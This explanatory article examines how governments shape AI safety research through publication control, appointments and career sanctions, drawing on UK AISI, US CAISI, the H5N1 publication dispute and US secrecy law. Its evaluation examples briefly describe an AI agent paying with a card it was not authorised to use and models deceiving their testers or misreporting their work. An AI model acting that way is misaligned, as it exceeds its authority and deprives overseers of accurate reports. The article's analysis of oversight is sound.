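# State influence over AI safety research: publication control, appointments and career sanctions

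## Who produces AI safety findings, and where a state can intervene

State influence over AI safety research is a government's power to affect what the world learns about the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI safety research finds, measures or reduces the harm AI systems can do. Some of it tests whether a chatbot gives real help with a nerve agent, and some of it studies whether a system behaves as its makers intended. A safety finding is a result that bears on whether a system is dangerous or whether a safeguard works. How much a government can influence a finding depends first on who paid for the work, who employs the researchers and who has the right to publish.

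Much of the research takes the form of evaluations. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined these as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties" and added that they are not pass/fail tests. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations, gave an example to the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A tester asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with many steps on its own, to book a flight. The older method checks only whether the agent made the right booking. An agent may pass that check but make a serious mistake along the way, such as paying with a card it was not authorized to use, and the tester can discover this only by reading the whole record of what the agent did. A report that gives only the end results can therefore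 be accurate and still omit such mistakes.

### Four kinds of organisation

Most evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, happen inside the companies that build them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote this in 2023 and added that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Outside testers have gained a good deal of access since then, but the company still pays for the research, employs the researchers and decides what to publish. It often publishes the findings in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and risks. A government can influence what is published only through a law, a contract or pressure on the company.

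Taxpayers fund a government institute, and most of its researchers are public employees. The institute decides whether to publish, but the politician above it has the final say. The British department gave two reasons for having such a body. Evaluations needed to be free of commercial pressure, and only governments could test for some national security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The second reason is a good one, but it also means that the public will never see some of the results in full.

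University researchers draw a salary from the university and project money from grants, and they usually decide for themselves what to publish, within the terms of the grant. Some of that money comes from the state. Britain's AI Security Institute says its grants to outside researchers total more than £15 million, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Researchers also move between universities and government. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich described working full time at the American government's institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Stanford paid him during that time, which US law permits, and he said that costing the government nothing was one of his chief qualifications.

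Independent nonprofits rely mostly on donations, employ their own staff and decide for themselves what to publish. They have few donors. Speaking at one such group, FAR.AI, Reich called it "a good bet" that any AI safety organisation in the area had money from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. Their larger weakness is access to models, without which the right to publish is of little use. The Associated Press notes that the big AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see, or forgo their evaluations altogether.

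### CAISI and UK AISI

The British institute came first, starting as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (both names are shortened to UK AISI). Reich, speaking a month later, saw this as a rebranding with little substantive change. The institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

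Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, at the time of Britain's AI summit in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Congress did not establish it by law. Reich, who was roughly its fifth employee, recalled that it was funded with "couch change" from the Commerce budget.

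In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. The institute was renamed again after an executive order in late September 2026. The order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

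The center's current remit, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessing foreign systems. It also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is an odd duty for a testing body, since foreign regulators would want to see a finding that an American model is dangerous.

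The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Both figures for CAISI are defensible. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million.

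Both comparisons use the same British figure, £66 million, which is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, so the Associated Press's one-eighth should be closer to one-ninth.

Reich said that Congress never funded the American institute, but FedScoop reports in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* that it received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Reich may have meant that the institute had no budget of its own in law and was funded from a share of its parent agency's money, but this is a guess.

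The gap between UK AISI and CAISI looks likely to persist. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised UK AISI another £120 million but did not say over how many years. The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, and a bill in the House of Representatives would write the centre into law with $20 million a year. IFP, which argues for a larger CAISI, estimates that it would cost $84 million for the centre to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

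Neither body is a regulator. The British founding paper disclaims responsibility for decisions to release a model, and in the United States, according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Both bodies depend on companies to give them access to models. NIST announced CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

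Reich thought voluntary testing was an easy bargain for a company to accept. The company can say that it isn't the only judge of its own models, and it can point to the testing if a disaster leads to lawsuits. At the institute, his worry was that the public would mistake a narrow set of tests for a certificate of safety. Voluntary access can also be extensive, since developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed.

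The US government can act forcefully on a frontier model without paying much attention to CAISI, its own testing centre. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the centre had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

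### From test to public report

The commerce secretary influences which risks CAISI studies by setting its remit, which is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and includes chemical weapons. Under that remit, CAISI could test whether an unreleased model can help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. NIST said that the testing agreements of May 2026 build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

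Priorities shift in Britain too. The AI Security Institute's 2023 founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation. Neither appears among the research areas the institute now gives as examples, though because these are only examples, the omission is weak evidence of a change. Choices of this kind are at least public, since anyone can read the remit and see what it leaves out.

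Next the company has to hand over the model. According to Reich, the agreements also set when information about the tests may be shared, so the company has some say over a finding before the tests produce it. A government that wants a different result can pressure the company at this stage with threats or favours, without a legal order. It can also cut off access for everyone. When an export control takes a model offline, university groups and nonprofits that relied on the public version can no longer test it.

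The 2026 agreements add a provision for testing in classified environments, where the state formally marks information as secret and limits it to people with a security clearance. Results from these tests will generally start out secret, and someone then has to argue for releasing them.

The test also needs staff to run it and someone to lead them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. This makes the staff hard to replace and gives whoever leads them a large say in which tests get done. The first of the three levers is the power over appointments. A government can choose the people who lead safety work, remove them, or leave a post empty. The White House removed one CAISI director in April 2026, four days into his job, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

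A government can also change whom the staff answer to. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would work under White House officials, and two former officials told the Associated Press of an informal duty to report to the White House. All of this rests on unnamed sources. Some people like the idea because they think a testing body close to the president might get more attention and money.

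After a test, many people work on the draft, and much of that work is ordinary science. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because the question was faulty. Experts from other agencies give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. Some will want to cut details that would help a poisoner, and they will often be right. But a superior who wants to spare a company or a minister embarrassment can request a similar cut in similar words, and readers of the published version cannot tell which motive was behind it.

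Publication control, the second lever, covers any power to stop, delay, edit or select findings before they reach the public. It is most obvious at the point of release. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, although NIST still lists one from that month, of a Chinese model.

An institute's findings can also be published outside its own reports. Companies can include them in system cards. Transformer counted multiple vulnerabilities from UK AISI in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and none from CAISI. Partners can publish findings too. In October 2026 the company Scale released DualChem, a standard test of chemistry risks. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark to come from Scale's work with CAISI.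 A government that wants to suppress a finding may therefore have to control several channels, including some outside the government. But if the company would rather not disclose a finding, the institute's report may be the only channel.

The third lever is the career sanction, in which an authority imposes or threatens the loss of a job, clearance, funding, visa, freedom to travel or reputation because of a researcher's work, speech or associations. It comes last in time but can affect every earlier step, even if few people are sanctioned. A chemist who has seen a colleague lose a clearance may soften her own draft before any reviewer sees it, or choose a safer question next time. This self-censorship among people who have not been punished is called the chilling effect.

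Evidence of retaliation is hard to find because people who fear it avoid speaking openly. Two former officials described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press only on condition of anonymity, to avoid repercussions for staff still there. Their caution shows that two people who know CAISI thought staff could suffer if they spoke publicly, but it does not establish that anyone there has.

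## When government control of research is legitimate and when it distorts

Ministers set research budgets, security officers remove dangerous instructions from reports, and reviewers send back drafts with bad statistics. These controls can all be legitimate, even though they change what the public reads about AI. Control becomes distortion when it would lead a careful reader, who has read everything published and knows the announced rules for publishing, to judge a system safer or more dangerous than the authority's own findings show.

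Announcing the rules matters most, because readers then know why something is missing. If a government announces that its institute will no longer study biased outputs, readers know that the institute doesn't report bias because it hasn't looked for it. If a report concludes that a model gives real help in making a nerve agent but omits the steps, readers still know how dangerous the model is. Quality review removes claims that the evidence does not support, so it should make the record more accurate. Government control distorts research when an institute finds a problem but doesn't report it, and readers take its silence as good news.

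Government control can count as distortion whatever the official's motive. An official who sincerely but wrongly believes a finding is flawed can mislead the public as badly as one protecting a friend. Motive is still useful as evidence, because an official who withholds whatever embarrasses his friends will mislead readers in a predictable direction.

### Choosing questions and deciding answers

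The presence of values in research may not be enough to show that government control has distorted it. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that science should not aim to exclude values, because evidence never settles a claim completely. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Doctors facing a deadly disease with no treatment can reasonably accept a new drug on thinner evidence than doctors facing a mild disease that already has a good treatment.

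Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses a method because it would make animals suffer. In an indirect role, a value only helps scientists decide whether the evidence is strong enough, given how bad each kind of error would be. She allows the direct role when people choose projects and methods, and when they decide what to do with the results. When scientists interpret evidence, she allows social and ethical values only the indirect role, since otherwise wanting an outcome would count as a reason to believe in it.

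Douglas's best-known example, in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000), comes from studies of dioxin, in which toxicologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which changes were cancerous. An AI evaluator can face the same difficulty when a model gives a false account of what it did on a task and she has to decide whether it deceived her or made a mistake. She can legitimately ask for more evidence before calling it deception if a false alarm would do serious harm, or for less if missing a real danger would be worse, but she shouldn't call it a mistake because a ministry wants that conclusion.

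Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objected that the distinction is ambiguous. Other critics doubted that it could be used to police scientists, since outsiders cannot see a scientist's reasoning and the scientist may not see it clearly either. Douglas replied that outsiders can look at patterns of argument. If new evidence reduces the uncertainty and the scientist does not change her position, either her values are very lopsided or she is using them in place of evidence. This reply is also useful for judging governments, whose motives are at least as hard to see.

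Choices of method can also distort research. Douglas recounts a case in which researchers used a strain of mouse known to be insensitive to oestrogen to test whether certain chemicals act like oestrogen. A government could similarly test a model for knowledge of dangerous chemistry with the model's refusals switched on, then report that the model has no such knowledge.

Douglas's distinction does not settle whether an authority may suppress a finding, though. She allows values a direct role in the decision to publish, which comes after the research has reached its conclusion. She accepts that some research should perhaps stay confidential, to stop weapons from spreading or to protect people's privacy. A minister who suppresses a sound report therefore damages the public record without corrupting the report's reasoning, and preventing that damage takes a rule about publication.

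### Political interference in the rule book

The US National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) defines interference as "inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication, or use of science". Interference is political when political officials carry it out or political considerations motivate it. The framework's examples of inappropriate influence include delaying a scientific product for any reason other than technical merit or advance notice. Read literally, this would forbid an agency to delay publishing a working attack for even a week while a company repairs the flaw it exploits.

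The *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), an order from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, comes closer to what is needed. Its definition of political interference also covers interference for "partisan, ideological, or regional advantage". Political appointees may set research priorities, but they should not suppress findings that may affect "individual, corporate or other interests". The order forbids unreasonable delay, but not all delay, and leaves room for classification. It also separates findings from policy advice. A tester could report officially that a model deceives people, but she would need approval to add that the government should stop buying it.

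The federal government has since moved away from these definitions. In May 2025 President Trump directed agencies to return to the integrity policies they had on January 19, 2021, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). The stated purpose of the order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, is to restore public faith in science, and it calls for reproducibility, rigour and unbiased peer review. The definition of scientific integrity on NIST's website once included a sentence listing protection from inappropriate influence among its hallmarks. By July 2026 that sentence no longer appeared in the definition on NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* page.

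The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) has set the rules for the whole department since August 2026. It binds political appointees and prohibits falsification, which includes omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate. Its definitions don't cover political interference or inappropriate influence. An appointee who cuts an inconvenient result from a report could still break the rules, but they would be harder to apply to one who never publishes the report. The department does count transparency as part of scientific integrity.

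### A test and four cases

To help identify distortion, we can ask whether the authority would have released the same technical finding if it had embarrassed someone else. If the answer changes with who looks bad, the decision was based on embarrassment, and the record will favour whoever the authority protects. The following four cases are invented.

Suppose an institute finds a way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model and withholds the working attack for 90 days while the developer repairs the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, works to a similar deadline. If every developer gets the same 90 days, the delay does not distort research. The public learns the details late, but under a rule it knows about. The delay does become a distortion if the repair fails and the institute gives a domestic developer another 90 days that it would refuse to a foreign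 one.

Suppose testers prove that a nationally favoured model deceives them, and the government withholds the proof until it has signed a trade deal. If the model had belonged to a rival country, the government would probably have released the proof at once. The delay neither fixes the model nor keeps useful information from attackers. Meanwhile, the other country is agreeing to terms it might refuse if it knew about the deception, and customers at home are relying on the model. Publishing the proof after the signing does not undo this, even if, as a defender of the government might argue, the deal will make the country richer and weighing such benefits is the government's job.

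The test does not apply when a new government openly changes the research agenda, for example by publishing a new remit under which its institute will stop studying bias and concentrate on cyberattacks, because there is no finding to release. The choice may still be a bad one. Douglas points out that the choice of projects shapes all the evidence people later have, and she cites the philosopher Hugh Lacey, who thought that genetically modified crops received far too much research effort compared with locally based ecological farming. That is a dispute about priorities, and voters can join it. Ending a single project a week after its first results reached the minister would be more suspicious.

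An institute that publishes flaws only in foreign models is a harder case, because every one of its reports may be true. If it also tests domestic models and shelves the results, it distorts the evidence, because readers will think foreign models are worse after seeing only half of the comparison. If it openly tests only foreign models, it has set a research agenda, and a sensible reader will not conclude that foreign models are worse. Publishing flaws only in foreign models can also have an innocent cause. Anyone can download some foreign models, whereas domestic companies may provide theirs under agreements that limit disclosure. In that case, the institute should at least mention the limits in its reports.

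The test often gives no clear answer. The worst findings tend to be both hazardous and embarrassing, so an authority may have a legitimate and an illegitimate reason to withhold them, each sufficient on its own. A government that withholds everything also passes easily, even though its public learns nothing. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* linked the June 2026 halt in CAISI's reports to security worries. The halt covered CAISI's model assessments generally, so changing the name of the developer reveals little.

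Distortion can also be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement about evidence. An official who wants 50 more trials before she calls a domestic model deceptive may be doing careful science. Comparing the number of trials she required for a foreign model would help settle the question, but sometimes no comparable foreign model exists. A single case rarely proves much, because nobody can observe what the authority would have decided if the model had been foreign. A list of findings over several years, with release dates and the reasons for each delay, would be better evidence.

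### The argument for withholding

The usual defence of withholding findings is safety. Laid out by premise, the argument is:

1. Some findings help attackers.
2. The authority can tell defenders privately.
3. The authority can distinguish harmful findings from embarrassing ones.
4. The authority's incentives favour safety.

If all four hold, the authority should have the power to withhold.

Much of the vocabulary for the claim about attackers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea can help someone even without the details, and attention hazards, where publicity draws people to something already known. A working method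 for getting round a model's safeguards is a data hazard. The news that a model can help with nerve agents is closer to an idea or attention hazard, and a fairly weak one, since people already discuss that danger in public.

The standard objection to restricting publication, which comes from computer security, is that attackers will find a flaw anyway and publishing it helps defenders fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the effect of publication depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge without it, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and spread it. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch and send it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work. Convincing propaganda written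 by a model, for example, exploits a weakness in human readers that a software patch cannot fix.

Publishing some findings helps attackers, and how much it helps depends on the finding. Proof that a model deceives its testers is of little use to an attacker, but it would matter a good deal to a hospital about to buy the model.

Telling defenders about a flaw privately works best when they are few and able to act. A developer can retrain its model, but a hospital that uses the model also needs to know, as do other laboratories building similar systems and legislators deciding whether to regulate them. No authority has a list of all these people. A developer told in secret may also do nothing, which is one reason many security researchers set a deadline after which they publish. Supporters of secrecy can reply that the authority could publish its general conclusion and share the details in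 confidence. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it has accepted that the conclusion itself can be public.

An authority that controls publication may struggle to tell harmful findings from embarrassing ones. Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes embarrassment hazards, in which disclosure damages someone's reputation. He was classifying risks, not recommending censorship, but an official could use this category to call a scandal a hazard without lying, since news that an approved model is unsafe might really hurt an alliance or a market. Specialists can apply a technical test by asking what a competent attacker could do with the text that he could not do before. This often works for a recipe, but it works less well when the harm depends on guesses about who will read the text and what they already know. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because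 an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

The claim about incentives is the weakest of the four. An official may lose her job for clearing a paper that a terrorist later uses, but she is usually safe if she withholds a warning, since few people will ever learn that it existed. These incentives favour withholding research even when publication would save more lives. The government may also want to protect a domestic company, and CAISI's remit already includes guarding American technology against foreign regulation. Defenders of state control reply that everyone else's incentives are worse. They argue that a company has a product to sell and a researcher can advance her career with an alarming result, while an elected government will lose votes over a catastrophe. That is true only if the catastrophe happens soon enough and voters can trace it back to what the government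 knew, which secrecy makes difficult.

The risk of helping attackers justifies a government in withholding dangerous details of safety research for a limited time. It rarely justifies hiding the conclusion that a system is dangerous, because that conclusion alone rarely helps attackers substantially.

### The H5N1 papers

A dispute over influenza research publicly tested much of this argument. In 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta that September and submitted a paper to *Science*,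 while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it accepted the idea hazard and tried to contain the data hazard. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full text would get it through a separate channel. The board could only advise, and the journals would cooperate only if the government could set up that channel.

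It could not do so in time, because nobody had settled who would qualify for the full text, who would keep it or how to share it lawfully across borders. In February 2012 a group of 22 experts at the World Health Organization concluded that redaction was not practical and favoured full publication after a delay. Telling defenders privately, which may look like the easiest part of the argument for secrecy, failed here. The defenders included health agencies in countries where the virus was circulating, some of which had supplied the samples that flu research depends on.

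The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. By then Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, although early news coverage had suggested they did. The board also heard evidence that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

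The board's original request was not distortion. The board defended it openly and wanted the alarming conclusion published, so the cuts would not have spared NIH any embarrassment for having paid for the work. The main complaint about official steering concerned the later decision to publish. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting seemed designed to produce that decision. If he was right, NIH had an interest in defending its own research, and openness served that interest. An authority's willingness to publish therefore does not prove that its incentives favour safety.

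The episode also gives only modest support to the idea that experts can reliably identify harmful findings. The board changed its recommendation within four months, partly because it had better information, and a third of the members voting still disagreed about one paper. Douglas describes decisions about this kind of virus research as highly charged debates about values, and the split vote fits that description. It is still unclear who was right, since nobody has shown that the papers led to an attack or prevented a pandemic.

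An AI institute's findings would be easier to suppress than the flu research. The flu researchers worked at universities, one of them had announced his result before the board reviewed it, and two powerful journals had a stake in the outcome. When government employees write an evaluation and their superiors withhold it, there may be no outside author to complain.

### The democratic case for political control

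There is a serious case for giving elected officials a large say over public research, including whether it is published. Taxpayers pay for the institute and are entitled to decide, through their representatives, what it should do. Its testers are unelected and have their own political opinions and careers, and in a small field many of them may share the same outlook and funders. If they could publish anything at any time, a few specialists could upset a negotiation or move a stock market with the government's authority behind them, and voters could not remove them if they were wrong.

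Douglas's account of evidence makes this case stronger. If someone has to judge whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger, it is not obvious why a tester should make that judgment for everyone. Elections exist to settle disagreements of this kind. The philosopher Gregor Betz, whom Douglas cites, argued that for the sake of democracy, scientists should keep social values out of their judgments. Douglas prefers that they state their values openly or work them out with others. On either view, a tester should not quietly set her own threshold for calling a model dangerous, because that decision is not hers alone.

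Elected officials may also know things that the testers do not. An intelligence agency might have learned that a particular group lacks a detail that looks harmless in a draft, and the minister may be unable to explain why it was cut without revealing the source. If an attack follows, the minister will have to answer for it in parliament.

All this justifies political control over an institute's budget, topics and general direction. It also justifies letting officials set the threshold for "dangerous", provided they do so publicly and before the results come in, and it supports narrow secrecy about hazardous details. The justification is much weaker when a finding bears on the government's own conduct, because voters can hold a minister to account only for what they can find out. A government that hides proof that a model it promoted is unsafe is using the power voters gave it to stop them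 from judging how it used that power. Giving legislators access to the secret findings, or other institutional remedies, could partly make up for this, but voters would still not know what was found.

The most difficult case is a restriction adopted openly. Suppose a parliament decides, after a public debate, that its institute will publish nothing about domestic models for two years. Everyone knows the rule, so the silence should not mislead a careful reader, and under the definition there is no distortion. The law could still do great harm, because people would keep using a dangerous system while a warning about it went unpublished. A majority can perhaps accept that risk for itself, but it has a much weaker claim to accept it for people in other countries who use the same models and had no vote.

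## Legal powers to stop or delay publication

Under American law, the government has no general power to suppress a finding about a dangerous AI system, but it has several narrower powers. Which of them applies depends mostly on who holds the finding and how that person got it. An agency can usually choose not to publish its own report, but if a newspaper obtains the report, the government will probably fail to stop it from printing. The legal position of most AI safety researchers is somewhere between these two cases.

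### Classification

Presidents, rather than Congress, have written most of the rules on classification. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. She has the authority to classify, which belongs to the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials who have received it from them in writing.
2. The information belongs to the government, is under its control, or comes from work done by it or for it.
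3. The information fits one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, or scientific matters "relating to the national security".
4. She can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

Many AI evaluations would fit the categories of information that officials can classify. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network concerns vulnerabilities, and a test of its chemistry knowledge may concern weapons. An official can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new, so a long table of test scores could be classified even if no single score would be.

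The official has to set a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If she cannot name one within ten years, the secrecy lasts ten years by default, and she can extend it to 25. Ten years is very long for an AI finding, since by then hardly anyone will be using the model it concerns.

Classification binds government staff, contractors and others who have agreed to protect secrets. An outsider who works out the same information from public sources has no such duty, although the Espionage Act of 1917 can sometimes apply to outsiders who pass on leaked defence information. People with authorised access who think a classification is wrong can challenge it before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The executive order on classification forbids retribution against them. Outsiders have a harder time challenging a classification because they may not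 know that the document exists.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Like the test for distortion in the previous section, this ban is hard to apply when a finding is both hazardous and embarrassing. The order has a more practical rule for documents that contain only a little secret material. The classifier should, whenever feasible, move that material into a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate more widely. An AI institute that followed this rule could publish its conclusion that a model is dangerous and withhold the instructions for using it to cause harm.

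In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* called for agencies to roll back over-classification, on the grounds that too much secrecy keeps experts out of national security work.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material or the use of that material to generate power is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it. It stays restricted until the government removes it from the category. The government has interpreted the law as covering even private citizens who never saw an official file. On that reading, a tester who got a chatbot to work out part of a nuclear weapon design could possess Restricted Data as soon as the chatbot answered. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI.

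### Withholding the government's own reports

A government rarely needs to classify a report to keep it from the public. The First Amendment protects people who want to speak, but it does not require an agency to publish what its staff write. A superior can ask for another review, cut a chapter or never release the report. As employees, the staff must follow that decision, which does not expire.

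The main way to challenge classification is a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can file one and, if refused, can appeal within the agency and then sue. The act exempts classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified" (quoted on the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* page), so a judge can check whether they are. In practice, judges defer heavily to agencies on national security. An agency can even classify a document after someone has requested it, if the agency's head or another senior official takes part personally.

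Other exemptions protect internal advice and confidential business information. Both could cover a good deal of CAISI's work, since much of it consists of drafts about unreleased models that companies supplied under agreements. A requester also has to know roughly what to ask for.

### Prepublication review

People must sign an agreement before they get access to secret information. For those who see the most sensitive intelligence, the agreement includes a lifelong duty to submit writing on related subjects for review before publication. Reviewers mark what they consider classified, and the author makes the cuts, negotiates or appeals. Lower courts have allowed agencies to remove only classified material. An author who thinks the reviewers have marked more than that can sue, but judges give great weight to the agency's account of the danger.

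The Supreme Court's main decision on such agreements is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp signed one when he joined the CIA in 1968. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Court ruled against him 6 to 3, in an unsigned opinion and without oral argument, because he had skipped the review, whether or not the reviewers would have cut anything. It made him hand over his profits and left in place an injunction requiring him to submit future writing about the agency.

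Five former officials later argued in *Edgar v. Haines* that the system was too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in 2021.

*Snepp* matters for AI because testing is moving into classified settings. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Researchers who join this work will need security clearances, and some may agree to submit their writing for government review even after they leave their jobs.

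### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government can also order private inventors to keep an invention secret, but only if they have applied for a patent. This power comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, now the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the head of an interested agency need only believe that publication might harm national security. If it has no such interest, the patent commissioner first decides whether publication might be harmful and, if so, shows the application to defence agencies. One of them must then conclude that publication would be harmful. In both cases, the commissioner must issue the order once the agency asks for it.

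An order lasts one year, and the commissioner renews it each year if the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. Orders in force during a war or declared national emergency last until some months after the war or emergency ends. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary, who oversees both the patent office and CAISI. Under the U.S. Code, someone who knowingly discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor can claim compensation, but the agency decides how much it thinks is just. If she does not settle, the agency may pay no more than 75% of that sum, and she has to sue for the rest.

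The patent office has been using this power more often. Steven Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 45 new orders in fiscal 2020 and 356 in fiscal 2024, when 6,471 were in force. The Navy requested almost half of the new orders in 2024. None of that year's new orders were "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors, although about half of the new orders in 2018 were. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called such orders constitutionally suspect and noted that the government had not released its current criteria.

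Patent secrecy orders do not affect most AI safety findings because nobody would try to patent them. A company could not patent the discovery that its model deceives people, but it might be able to patent a better way to detect deception. It could avoid the risk of a secrecy order by not applying for a patent.

### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) studied the effects of the government's large-scale use of secrecy orders. Between 1940 and 1945, the patent office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in every 25 applications. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other technologies. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945. From 2005 to 2015, by comparison, it received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 orders.

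Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in archives, excluding those from the atomic bomb project, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He couldn't simply compare these with ordinary patents, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. He used the mass release to study later inventions, comparing long and short periods of secrecy while allowing for technical field and filing year. An application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months. He also used about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret.

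He measured the effect on firms by comparing their patenting before and after the war according to how much of their wartime work the government had made secret. Relative to their patenting in the early 1930s, firms with all their wartime applications in a field under secrecy orders were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than firms with hardly any. The difference was still about 25 points in 1956–60. Small firms and firms without a government research contract reacted most strongly.

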